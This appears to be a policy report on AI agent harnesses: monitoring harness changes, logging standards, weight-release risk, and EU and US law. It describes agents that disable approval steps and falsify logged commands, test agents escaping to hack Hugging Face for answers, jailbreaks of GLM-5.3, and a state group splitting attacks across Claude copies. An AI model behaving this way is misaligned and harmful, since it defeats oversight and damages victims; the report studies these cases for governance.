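Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose that auditors monitor whether an agent is extending its own harness, for example by writing new tools and keeping them. A developer could monitor its products and internal agents in the same way. Reassessing after every prompt edit would be impractical, but the developer could look more closely when an agent gains new tools or wider permissions, or when its score on a fixed set of tasks clearly jumps.

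The gain that triggers an alarm needs to be chosen carefully, because scores also change by chance. In Liu and Han's experiments, rerunning the same system on hard software bugs typically changed 13% of the outcomes. If 13 of 100 results flip at random, the change in the total score has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points (the square root of 13). An alarm set at a gain of 5 points would go off by chance after about one update in ten, even if none of the updates helped. More tasks or repeated runs would reduce false alarms, but each check would take more computation.

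It is also hard to define when a harness has grown, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues admit that they have no clear test. An agent that writes a check for its code is doing ordinary work, but running that check can amount to gaining a new tool. In Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, an agent's tools and setup are specified in files that an auditor can compare. Agents can also write and run their own code during a task, but Inspect does not record whether doing so has extended what they can reach.

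In October 2026, Gertler and colleagues proposed a standard record of the harness that would cover such changes. It has five parts:

1. What the developer ships, including the exact version, the model, and a description of each of the eight harness components.
2. Which parts may change, and who can authorize a change.
3. The configuration in use when a run begins.
4. Every material change during the run, with who or what requested it, who authorized it, how long it lasted and whether anyone reversed it.
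5. The configuration and outcome when the run ends.

A change is material if it affects any of the eight components, the choice of model, or the ability to keep and undo changes. An auditor could then see together the three edits the imagined agent in the first section used to weaken its own controls, and evaluators could tell whether a product still used the harness they had tested.

The record would not measure capability, so it could prompt a new test but not replace one. To compare two recorded harnesses fairly, evaluators would still have to control the conditions around them. *EvoX* (2026) describes a method that does this while leaving each harness its own prompts, tools and error-recovery methods.

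Much of the information already exists. Gertler and colleagues used public documentation to fill in an example for Claude Code. They found that Claude Code does not produce the three records for individual runs, although someone could partly reconstruct them from its logs. The proposal does not require companies to publish source code or private prompts, but even a general description may reveal design choices that they regard as trade secrets. Gertler and colleagues think pressure to adopt the proposal would most likely come from leaderboards and large customers that require disclosure.

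An agent that can turn off an approval step might also be able to leave that change out of the log. Gertler and colleagues therefore want the log kept where the agent cannot edit it and regularly compared with the configuration in use. Protected storage alone would not be enough. In the July incident, agents shared ways to make the recorded commands differ from the ones they ran, and an independent investigation found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

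## Who can observe the harness, and what that means for releasing weights

A protected log helps only the people who can read it, and an attacker who builds a harness has no reason to keep a log. Everyone else has to infer what the harness does from traffic through their own systems. How much they can learn depends mainly on where the model runs.

### What each party sees

| Party | Usually sees | Usually cannot see | Can respond by |
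|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests, replies, timing and account details | The program that sends the requests, and calls to other companies' models | Refusing, limiting use or banning accounts |
| Cloud host | Who rents the computers and how heavily they use them | What the computers are working on | Suspending the customer |
| Harness vendor | Workflows, settings and tool calls, if the product reports them | Changes that users make to their own copies | Changing the product or closing accounts |

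If someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computers, in a harness they wrote, nobody else need see anything.

A model provider can see much of a harness. A frozen model retains nothing between calls, so every call must include the instructions, the list of tools and the latest results. If an automatic search finds a better prompt, the provider receives that prompt in full. The provider cannot see the code that chooses what to send next or, more importantly, the scorer that guided the search.

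A search also repeats the same tasks under slightly different instructions. Testing 60 harnesses on 50 tasks, for example, takes 3,000 runs. A provider could look for this pattern, but a company tuning a customer-service assistant would produce it too.

Each party sees less when a user combines several companies' products. In the blog post *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, the writer kept Anthropic's harness but sent its requests through a routing service, OpenRouter, to the Chinese model Kimi K3. Anthropic's checks on requests to Claude would not have covered this work, because Claude was not answering. Whoever ran Kimi K3 could see the requests but had no control over the harness. An orchestrator like the one described earlier, which directs 16 commercial models, can split a job so that each provider sees only a few steps.

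The largest open-weight models are hard to run privately. Inkling, an American one, has 975 billion weights. Even at one byte per weight, it would need the memory of at least 13 Nvidia H100 chips. Most individuals would have to rent those from a cloud host, though a government or a rich criminal group could buy them. But models small enough for a consumer graphics chip catch up with the frontier within a year or less, according to an August 2025 estimate in *Open-weight models*, a page that collects findings by the research group Epoch AI.

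### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code to break into organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a few successful intrusions.

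The group had built its own harness around Claude Code. The harness split each operation into small technical jobs for separate copies of Claude, tracked progress and combined the results. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs. The group's own programming mainly connected them to the model, so its contribution was almost entirely to C.

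The sustained activity eventually revealed the campaign. At its peak the system made thousands of requests, several per second, faster than any person could have typed them. Over the next ten days Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organizations where appropriate.

Anthropic does not give a start date, so outsiders cannot tell how many days detection took, but it came too late to stop the group from breaking into some of its targets. There is also evidence that the group had already passed lasting access to other teams, which banning a Claude account does not remove.

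Anthropic's monitoring still allowed it to ban the accounts it found and reconstruct the operation in enough detail to describe its stages and who did what in each. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own servers, no provider would have had accounts to ban or records to examine. The victims might have noticed the intrusions, but they would have had trouble learning anything about the model or the harness.

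One detected campaign can't show what share of such campaigns providers catch. Anthropic also says it sees only the use of Claude. Nobody ran the same operation without the harness, so how much it added is unknown. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Better code for checking results might remove part of that obstacle without any change to the model.

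### What cloud hosts could add

Goemans and colleagues consider how cloud companies could address misuse on rented computers. The companies could verify their customers' identities, as banks do, though critics consider this incompatible with privacy rules. They could also scan some customers' activity automatically and keep logs only when a precise filter indicates a particular kind of misuse. This monitoring is easier when the company runs the model for the customer. When the customer rents bare hardware, it might require advances in confidential computing, which protects data from the company even during processing.

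A host could instead watch for unusually heavy computing, but this works only if the misuse requires it, and recent prices make that doubtful. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models up to 100 million tokens for a simulated attack on a company network. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the others, and a real attacker would probably need many runs. But a hundred runs with it would cost about $119, which a cloud company would be unlikely to notice.

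False alarms are another difficulty, because misuse is rare. Suppose 10 of a host's million customers are attackers, and a filter flags 90% of attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 9 attackers and about 1,000 innocent customers. Goemans and colleagues think combining signals is the most promising approach. If a second, independent signal flags 80% of attackers and 1% of everyone else, both signals will flag about 7 attackers and 10 innocent customers, few enough for people to review.

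These rates are invented, and real signals would overlap more because legitimate security firms do similar work at similarly large volumes. Goemans and colleagues would spare verified users whose activity fits their stated purpose. Verification therefore matters, because attackers have a reason to pose as a security firm, as the espionage group did with Claude. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has investigated the legal, commercial and technical feasibility of cloud monitoring in depth.

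### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A company that hosts its own model can respond to a better harness by adding a filter, limiting access to verified customers or withdrawing the model. AISI notes that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, since people can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it where nobody is monitoring. A developer deciding whether to release weights therefore has to allow for harnesses that do not exist yet.

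Anthropic used this flexibility with Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help. At first, the company gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

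In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its model GLM-5.3, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed no Chinese lab had publicly done this before, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of that training are in the weights, so a person running a downloaded copy can leave out the screening and monitoring.

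After the release, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the nonprofit SaferAI independently found that the previous model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in its test, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

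Hosting is not fully reversible, though. The company has to notice that a better harness exists, and none of the three large developers discussed earlier commits to retesting a model for that reason. The company also cannot take back what users have already obtained, such as a program that a strong model wrote to improve a weaker one. Permanence also has value for honest users. AISI's list of the benefits of open weights includes keeping data private and being able to rely on a model that no provider can alter or discontinue.

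### How long a safety margin lasts

Suppose a developer could measure a model's effective capability on a scale like the compute-equivalent gain described earlier, and releases a model that is a factor of M below the level it considers dangerous. If better harnesses multiply effective capability by r each year, the margin lasts

$$t=\frac{\ln M}{\ln r}\ \text{years}$$

With a tenfold margin and gains that triple capability every year, this is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. Both numbers are invented, so it is worth seeing how the answer changes:

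| Yearly gain from harnesses | 3-fold margin | 10-fold margin | 100-fold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 6.0 years | 12.6 years | 25.3 years |
| 2 times | 1.6 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 1.0 year | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 0.6 years | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

The sixfold row could describe harnesses tripling capability each year while cheaper computing doubles what an attacker gets for the same money. Raising the margin from tenfold to a hundredfold only doubles the time until it is used up, and it means releasing a far weaker model.

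A hosted model needs a much smaller margin than released weights. If its developer reassesses it every six months and takes another month to act, the margin has to cover seven months of gains. At a threefold yearly rate, that is a factor of 1.9. Released weights still in use after five years would need a factor of 243.

However, steady growth for five years is a strong assumption. The experiments with repeated attempts and improved harnesses suggest that gains on many tasks level off. If no harness ever multiplies a model's capability by more than six, a tenfold margin never runs out. The formula is mainly useful for showing that a developer would need to know how fast the gains come and where they stop.

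Hosting the model for a while before releasing the weights would provide some of that information. Suppose the best outside harness multiplies effective capability by 1.2 over six months. At that pace, a tenfold margin would last 6.3 years. If capability doubled in six months instead, the margin would last 1.7 years. The early months may overstate the long-term rate, because people fix the easiest mismatches between a new model and their tools first.

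### How far open models are behind

Another way to judge a release is by how long closed models have already had the same abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI) reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking in October 2026, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In mid-2026, AISI found a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests through most of 2025.

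The gap in general ability looks smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each open model's score on a broad index, and counted the days since. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The figure grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Raschka cautions that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

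The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can tune models to public tests, which may therefore understate the lag.

All these estimates compare models in the testers' own setups. But an attacker can combine an open model with a specialized harness, so the lag for the whole system is what matters to defenders. If such a harness improved performance as much as two months of model progress (again an invented figure), a defender who expected six or seven months to prepare would have four or five.

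Cheaper models also let more people run harness searches. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro came out five months later and performed about as well on AISI's shorter hacking tasks. Trying 60 harnesses on 50 tasks would cost $37,500 at the first price and $840 at the second. Harder tasks would cost more, but the difference is large enough that a hobbyist could afford a search that once required a company's budget.

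Defenders sometimes have only days. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studies the period between a software maker publishing a fix and users receiving it. GLM-5.3 used fixes for the Firefox browser to produce a working attack on six recent releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The model is not small, and the result does not separate its ability from that of the software around it. But the result does show that an open model can already produce such attacks at modest cost, with no provider able to notice.

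### How release assessments treat the harness

AISI tested models with a fixed setup. On 70 short hacking tasks, it gave each model five attempts and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, and writes that it probably underestimated them slightly as a result.

"Slightly" may be too optimistic for longer attacks. AISI's main simulation is a 32-step attack on a network of about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. A different harness may not help if the model lacked the skill, but better memory and planning code might get it further if it lost track of its plan. Outsiders can improve those parts of a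 harness most easily.

OpenAI took a different approach in August 2025, before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained gpt-oss further to make it as dangerous as they could, giving it web browsing for biology tasks and a coding environment for hacking contests. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields, and was not far ahead of other open models. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

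This imitates a determined attacker much better than a test of the unmodified model does. It covers the harness only partly, because the researchers worked mainly on changing the weights. The conclusion holds for the tools they gave the model in 2025, and would need an added margin to account for later tools.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has assessed Z.ai's models as they came out. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Such a ranking shows which models are ahead at the time, but doesn't estimate what any of them will do in next year's harness.

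Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation significantly understates the risk, and that tests should measure the model together with its harness, tools and degree of autonomy. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cyber services to the US government, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the measurements of harness gains support the general point. The natural extension of OpenAI's method would be to fine-tune the model, run a harness search on a realistic budget, and then compare the result with the danger threshold.

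### Does the harness change the case for release?

Some people doubt that this should weigh much in a release decision. Their most direct reason is the objection mentioned earlier, that the base model still limits the results. GLM-5.2's failure to get through AISI's network is consistent with that. But the limit can move a long way. Goemans and colleagues cite a method of combining many answers that let a Qwen model with four billion weights match o3-mini, a much stronger reasoning model from OpenAI. The limit is a good reason to worry less about a very small model, but a moderate gain is enough to matter for a model released just below a danger threshold.

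Once weights are public, fine-tuning may well be a larger worry than harness optimization. Anyone who has the weights can train away the refusals, which AISI describes as often easy. AISI had little need to do this in its own tests, because DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally and complied after a few repeated attempts. An optimized harness's potential to weaken safety-tuned behavior therefore matters far less for open weights than for hosted models, whose weights users cannot change. This argument is persuasive only for refusals, not ability, because someone can both fine-tune a model and build a harness for it, and can even train the model to work well in that harness.

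Closed models also gain from better harnesses, which may preserve their lead, although the weaker model gained more in Qian and colleagues' study. Even if the lead stays the same, a small business with outdated software is at greater risk, because an attacker only has to be good enough to get into its systems, however good the best closed model has become. The lead helps if defenders use the better models to fix vulnerabilities before attackers' tools improve.

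Defenders have used Mythos Preview to find 10,000 vulnerabilities. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can benefit defenders too, and a harness that finds flaws is useful to whoever owns the software. Defenders have an advantage because they can access their own source code and, for now, stronger models. But after finding a flaw, they have to write a fix, test it, and get millions of users to install it. The Firefox experiment exploited this delay. Better harnesses for finding flaws will therefore help defenders most where updates reach users quickly.

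The most influential argument for release concerns marginal risk, the risk a new model adds beyond what people can already do with existing ones. If an equally capable model is already available for download, withholding another protects nobody. Uren (2026) made a related point about closed models in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, arguing that restrictions on Mythos mattered less as open models approached its capabilities.

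Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had gone further, writing that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. Lambert thought a leak would have sped up existing trends without causing a sudden jump in risk. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed in October. Lambert still largely holds the earlier view but is nervous about it, and no longer thinks "fine" is the right word for what looks like an expensive and turbulent period for the software industry. It is too early to say who was right. Nobody has shown how many of the October incidents involved open models.

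Harnesses complicate the marginal-risk argument because the difference between two models depends on the harness used to compare them. In an invented example, an existing open model gets each step of a 32-step task right 80% of the time, and a new model 90%. Without checks or retries, the existing model completes the task 0.08% of the time and the new one 3.4%, so an assessor might reasonably call the added risk small. In a harness that reliably checks each step and allows one retry, those rates rise to 27% and 72%. The effect is general for long chains of steps, so a comparison made in a plain harness can miss most of what a new model adds.

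The argument also depends on where the comparison starts. If ten releases in a row each add 20% to the capability that anyone can download, every developer can truthfully say that its own model changed little, but together they have multiplied that capability by more than six. A fixed danger threshold avoids this problem, but it can lead a developer to withhold a model that is no worse than what is already public. A developer could reasonably use both tests, first releasing the model if it stays below the threshold by a clear margin when fine-tuned and run in the best available harness. If it doesn't, the developer could still release it, but only if existing open models clearly do as well when tested the same way.

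## What current law requires of model makers and harness builders

Suppose company A trains a language model and sells access to it in Europe and the United States. Company B publishes a harness that doubles the share of software flaws the model can find but leaves the model's weights unchanged. Company C uses the two together to break into a photo storage service and delete thousands of customers' pictures.

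C has committed a crime almost anywhere, since laws against breaking into computers apply regardless of the tool used. The legal position of A and B is much less clear. Most rules written for AI apply to whoever trained the model, and depend on how much computation the training took. B did not train a model, so a victim who wants compensation from B has to rely on general liability law, which courts have only begun to apply to AI.

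### Models and systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates models and systems separately. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. A system is a product that uses such a model, such as a chatbot. If A supplies a model and B builds it into a system for the EU market, A is the provider of the model and B may be the provider of the system, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

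A must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act also presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. These additional duties also apply to A if it used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train its model.

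B's duties depend on what its system is for. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that sends a general-purpose chat system a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist. Because the Act classifies recruitment as a high-risk use, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with a long list of duties, even though it changed nothing in the model.

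The Act can therefore apply to someone who builds only a harness. But its high-risk list covers areas such as hiring, education and credit, not general tools for finding software flaws. B could have fewer legal obligations for a tool that helps attackers than for one that sorts CVs. If B releases its harness as free, open-source code, most of the Act's rules for systems do not apply.

The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties. The EU Council gave final approval to a package of changes in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those inside regulated products.

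Agents are harder to fit into these rules. Schnurr imagines a general office assistant that gains tools and planning, then starts doing high-risk work that nobody deployed it to do. The rule that makes a company responsible for a change of purpose assumes that somebody chose the new purpose. Schnurr thinks the rule suits such agents poorly and that the Commission may need to say who is responsible. The Commission was still drafting guidelines on these matters in June 2026.

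### The one-third test

The AI Act does not define when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. In its guidelines, the Commission answers that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, it compares the computation used for the modification with the computation used to train the original model:

$$F_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,F_{\text{original}}$$

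A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a threshold of one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

The test counts training computation. For most models, that means computation that directly contributes to updating the weights, so a harness search doesn't count. For models with systemic risk, it generally means all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the generation of private training data. A lawyer might try to stretch this to cover a search for better prompts.

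It would make no practical difference. A search with 3,000 runs of a million tokens each processes 3 billion tokens. If the model uses 100 billion weights for each token, the search takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. One third of the compute used to train A is 10²⁶ operations, about 170,000 times as much.

Training a controller falls short too. The Commission estimates the training computation of a typical language model as

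$$F \approx 6PD$$

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Qwen3-8B, the model that became Orchestrator-8B, has about 8 billion weights and learned from about 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A third of that is 5.8 × 10²³. The generous estimate given earlier for training the orchestrator, 4 × 10²² operations, is about a fourteenth of that.

But the one-third figure is only an indicator. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that computation is not the only thing that could make a change significant. B's harness greatly changed what people can do with the model, so a regulator could argue that B should count as a provider. The regulator would first have to treat the harness as a modification of the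 model, which looks difficult because B has no control over the weights, and the guidelines suggest that such control may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model.

The Commission set the threshold where it expected a modification to produce a significant change. This threshold may be reasonable for fine-tuning, but the experiments described earlier show large gains from harnesses that involved no training. The Commission calls training computation an imperfect proxy for capability and says its approach may change.

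### What A has to foresee

If B is not a provider of the model, A remains the provider. Orrick examined the similar case of a customer who fine-tunes a model but stays below the threshold. The firm found no explicit rule, but read the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible for the modified model. The Act does not require the customer to tell the provider anything, so Orrick advises providers to put reporting duties and audit rights into their contracts. A could do this with its paying customers, but B may have published its harness without signing a contract with A.

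The EU's Code of Practice addresses harnesses more directly. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Under its part on systemic risk, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories accept that they should consider the system architecture, other software that might surround the model, and the computing resources available when it runs, so far as these are reasonably foreseeable. They also agree to run lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. Each company chooses its own triggers, which can include the model's tools and the amount of computation at answer time.

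This chapter covers providers of models, not providers of systems. A is therefore supposed to consider harnesses like B's before anyone has written them, while B has no matching duty to assess how its harness affects A's model.

How much A must foresee is open to argument. Anyone could have predicted that somebody would build a harness for finding software flaws, since Google did so with Big Sleep in 2024, but the size of the gain is much harder to predict. Under a sensible reading, A would have to test its model with good tools and leave a margin, but would not be at fault for missing one unusually effective design. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how the law is interpreted.

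The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

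The Commission still depends heavily on what companies tell it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into another company in July. The Commission would find it even harder to learn about B's harness, because A might not know about it either.

### California and New York

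The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, so the main duties come from states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release such a model or a substantially modified version. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

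A is covered because of its training run. B would be covered only if it trained a frontier model of its own. Even training a controller on the scale of Orchestrator-8B would use less than 1/2,000 of the computation needed to qualify as a frontier model.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. In the example, the model contributed a great deal, so A cannot use this exception to ignore harnesses when it assesses its model.

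But the definition covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. C's attack is too small, and C directed it, so A would probably not have to report the attack even if it found out about it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law closely, with the same computation and revenue thresholds. Its deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, shorter than California's, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. B falls outside this law for the same reason. Neither law lets the photo service or its customers sue A for violations.

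### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves." According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the signatories call the accord "morally binding," and it leaves room for later federal legislation.

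*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. If A is one of the six, an auditor might ask how it accounts for other people's harnesses. The accord places no requirements on B. It carries no legal penalty of its own, though a company that advertises its commitments and then ignores them could be sued for deceiving the public.

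### Negligence, and C's crime in between

Victims who want compensation usually have to turn to older law. In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the harm. American courts sometimes weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, a comparison that Judge Learned Hand wrote as a formula in 1947. In a slightly updated form, leaving out a precaution is careless if

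$$k < (p_0-p_1)\,L$$

where k is the cost of the precaution, L is the loss, and p₀ and p₁ are the chances of that loss without the precaution and with it.

Suppose B could make its harness check that users own the software they are testing. The check costs $200,000 and cuts the chance of a $50 million loss from 2% to 1%. That reduces the expected loss by $500,000, so leaving the check out looks careless. But if B publishes its code, anyone can delete the check. If the chance of a loss then falls only to 1.9%, the expected loss falls by just $50,000, and B can reasonably leave the check out. The law might therefore require this precaution of a company that runs the harness as an online service but not of one that gives the code away, even though a harness that has been given away is harder to control.

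The general kind of harm must also have been foreseeable, even if the exact attack was not. This is easy to show for B, whose harness exists to find flaws. A's safety tests could help either side. If A reported that better tools might make the model dangerous, that report is evidence that A took care, but also that A foresaw the danger.

A and B's best defense is that C deliberately committed the crime. Courts traditionally held that a deliberate crime by someone else breaks the chain of causation. American courts now generally make an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a building manager who leaves the master keys on an unattended desk may have to pay for the burglary that follows. The question for A and B is then whether a reasonable company would have guarded against people like C. A can also argue that B's harness broke the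 chain, but that defense is weaker because publishing a harness is legal and common.

Even a sympathetic court might award little. If C could easily have found the same flaw with another model or harness, the victims will struggle to show that A or B caused their loss. American courts also often refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses, so the photo service may not recover its lost income.

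### Defective products

Under product liability, unlike negligence, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without having been careless. Whether software counts as a product is still unsettled in the United States. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, but that was an early ruling in one case.

A would have a further defense under American law. A company that supplies a sound component is usually not liable for a defective product that someone else builds with it, unless the supplier took a substantial part in designing that product. A's defense would be weaker if its engineers had helped B tune the harness.

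In the EU, software counts as a product under the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain harms, including injury, damage to private property and loss of data that they did not use for work. The photo service's customers could therefore claim for their pictures, but the service could not claim for lost business. If the technology makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

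C's crime would matter less under this directive, because another person's contribution to the harm does not by itself reduce a manufacturer's liability. The customers would still need to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. B could reply that its harness found flaws exactly as intended. A court would have to decide whether the public can expect such a tool to include some protection against misuse.

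The directive also treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it, as a manufacturer. Unless other product safety law sets a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

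This definition does not depend on computation, so B might meet it by selling the harness together with A's model. The European Commission also states that its AI Act guidelines do not apply to liability law, so staying below the one-third threshold would not protect B. However, if A had predicted in its risk assessment that people would build harnesses that find software flaws, B's change would not be unforeseen and would not count as a substantial modification of the model.

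B would still be the manufacturer of its own software if it sold the harness. But the directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who posts an equally dangerous free, open-source harness would owe the customers nothing under it.

If A put its model on the market before December 9, 2026, the old 1985 directive still applies to it, and lawyers have long disputed whether that directive covers software. Negligence claims in Europe depend on each country's law, because the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025.

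### California's suit against OpenAI

The agents that escaped from OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). California alleged that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the summary of its complaint in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

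Hugging Face reported that the agents accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, though it may have meant only its own customers' data.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. The suit alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. It does not claim negligence. The state wants court orders to stop the practices, repayment of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Those penalties would total $400,000 if a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named, and far more if it counted every customer OpenAI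 had misled. At the lower count, the orders and the profits would probably matter more than the penalties.

Foreseeability is still central to the dispute. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, and enough of the incidents happened before July, OpenAI could hardly argue that another escape was unforeseeable.

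OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That reply may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it also makes the attack look more foreseeable. OpenAI also points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since. The case is at an early stage, and the state still has to prove its allegations.

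A win for California would not settle the example, because OpenAI filled the roles of A, B and C. It trained the models, set up the evaluation and ran it, and no outsider's crime came between its decisions and the harm. The case could still affect A by showing how a court treats a developer's internal records as evidence of what it knew.

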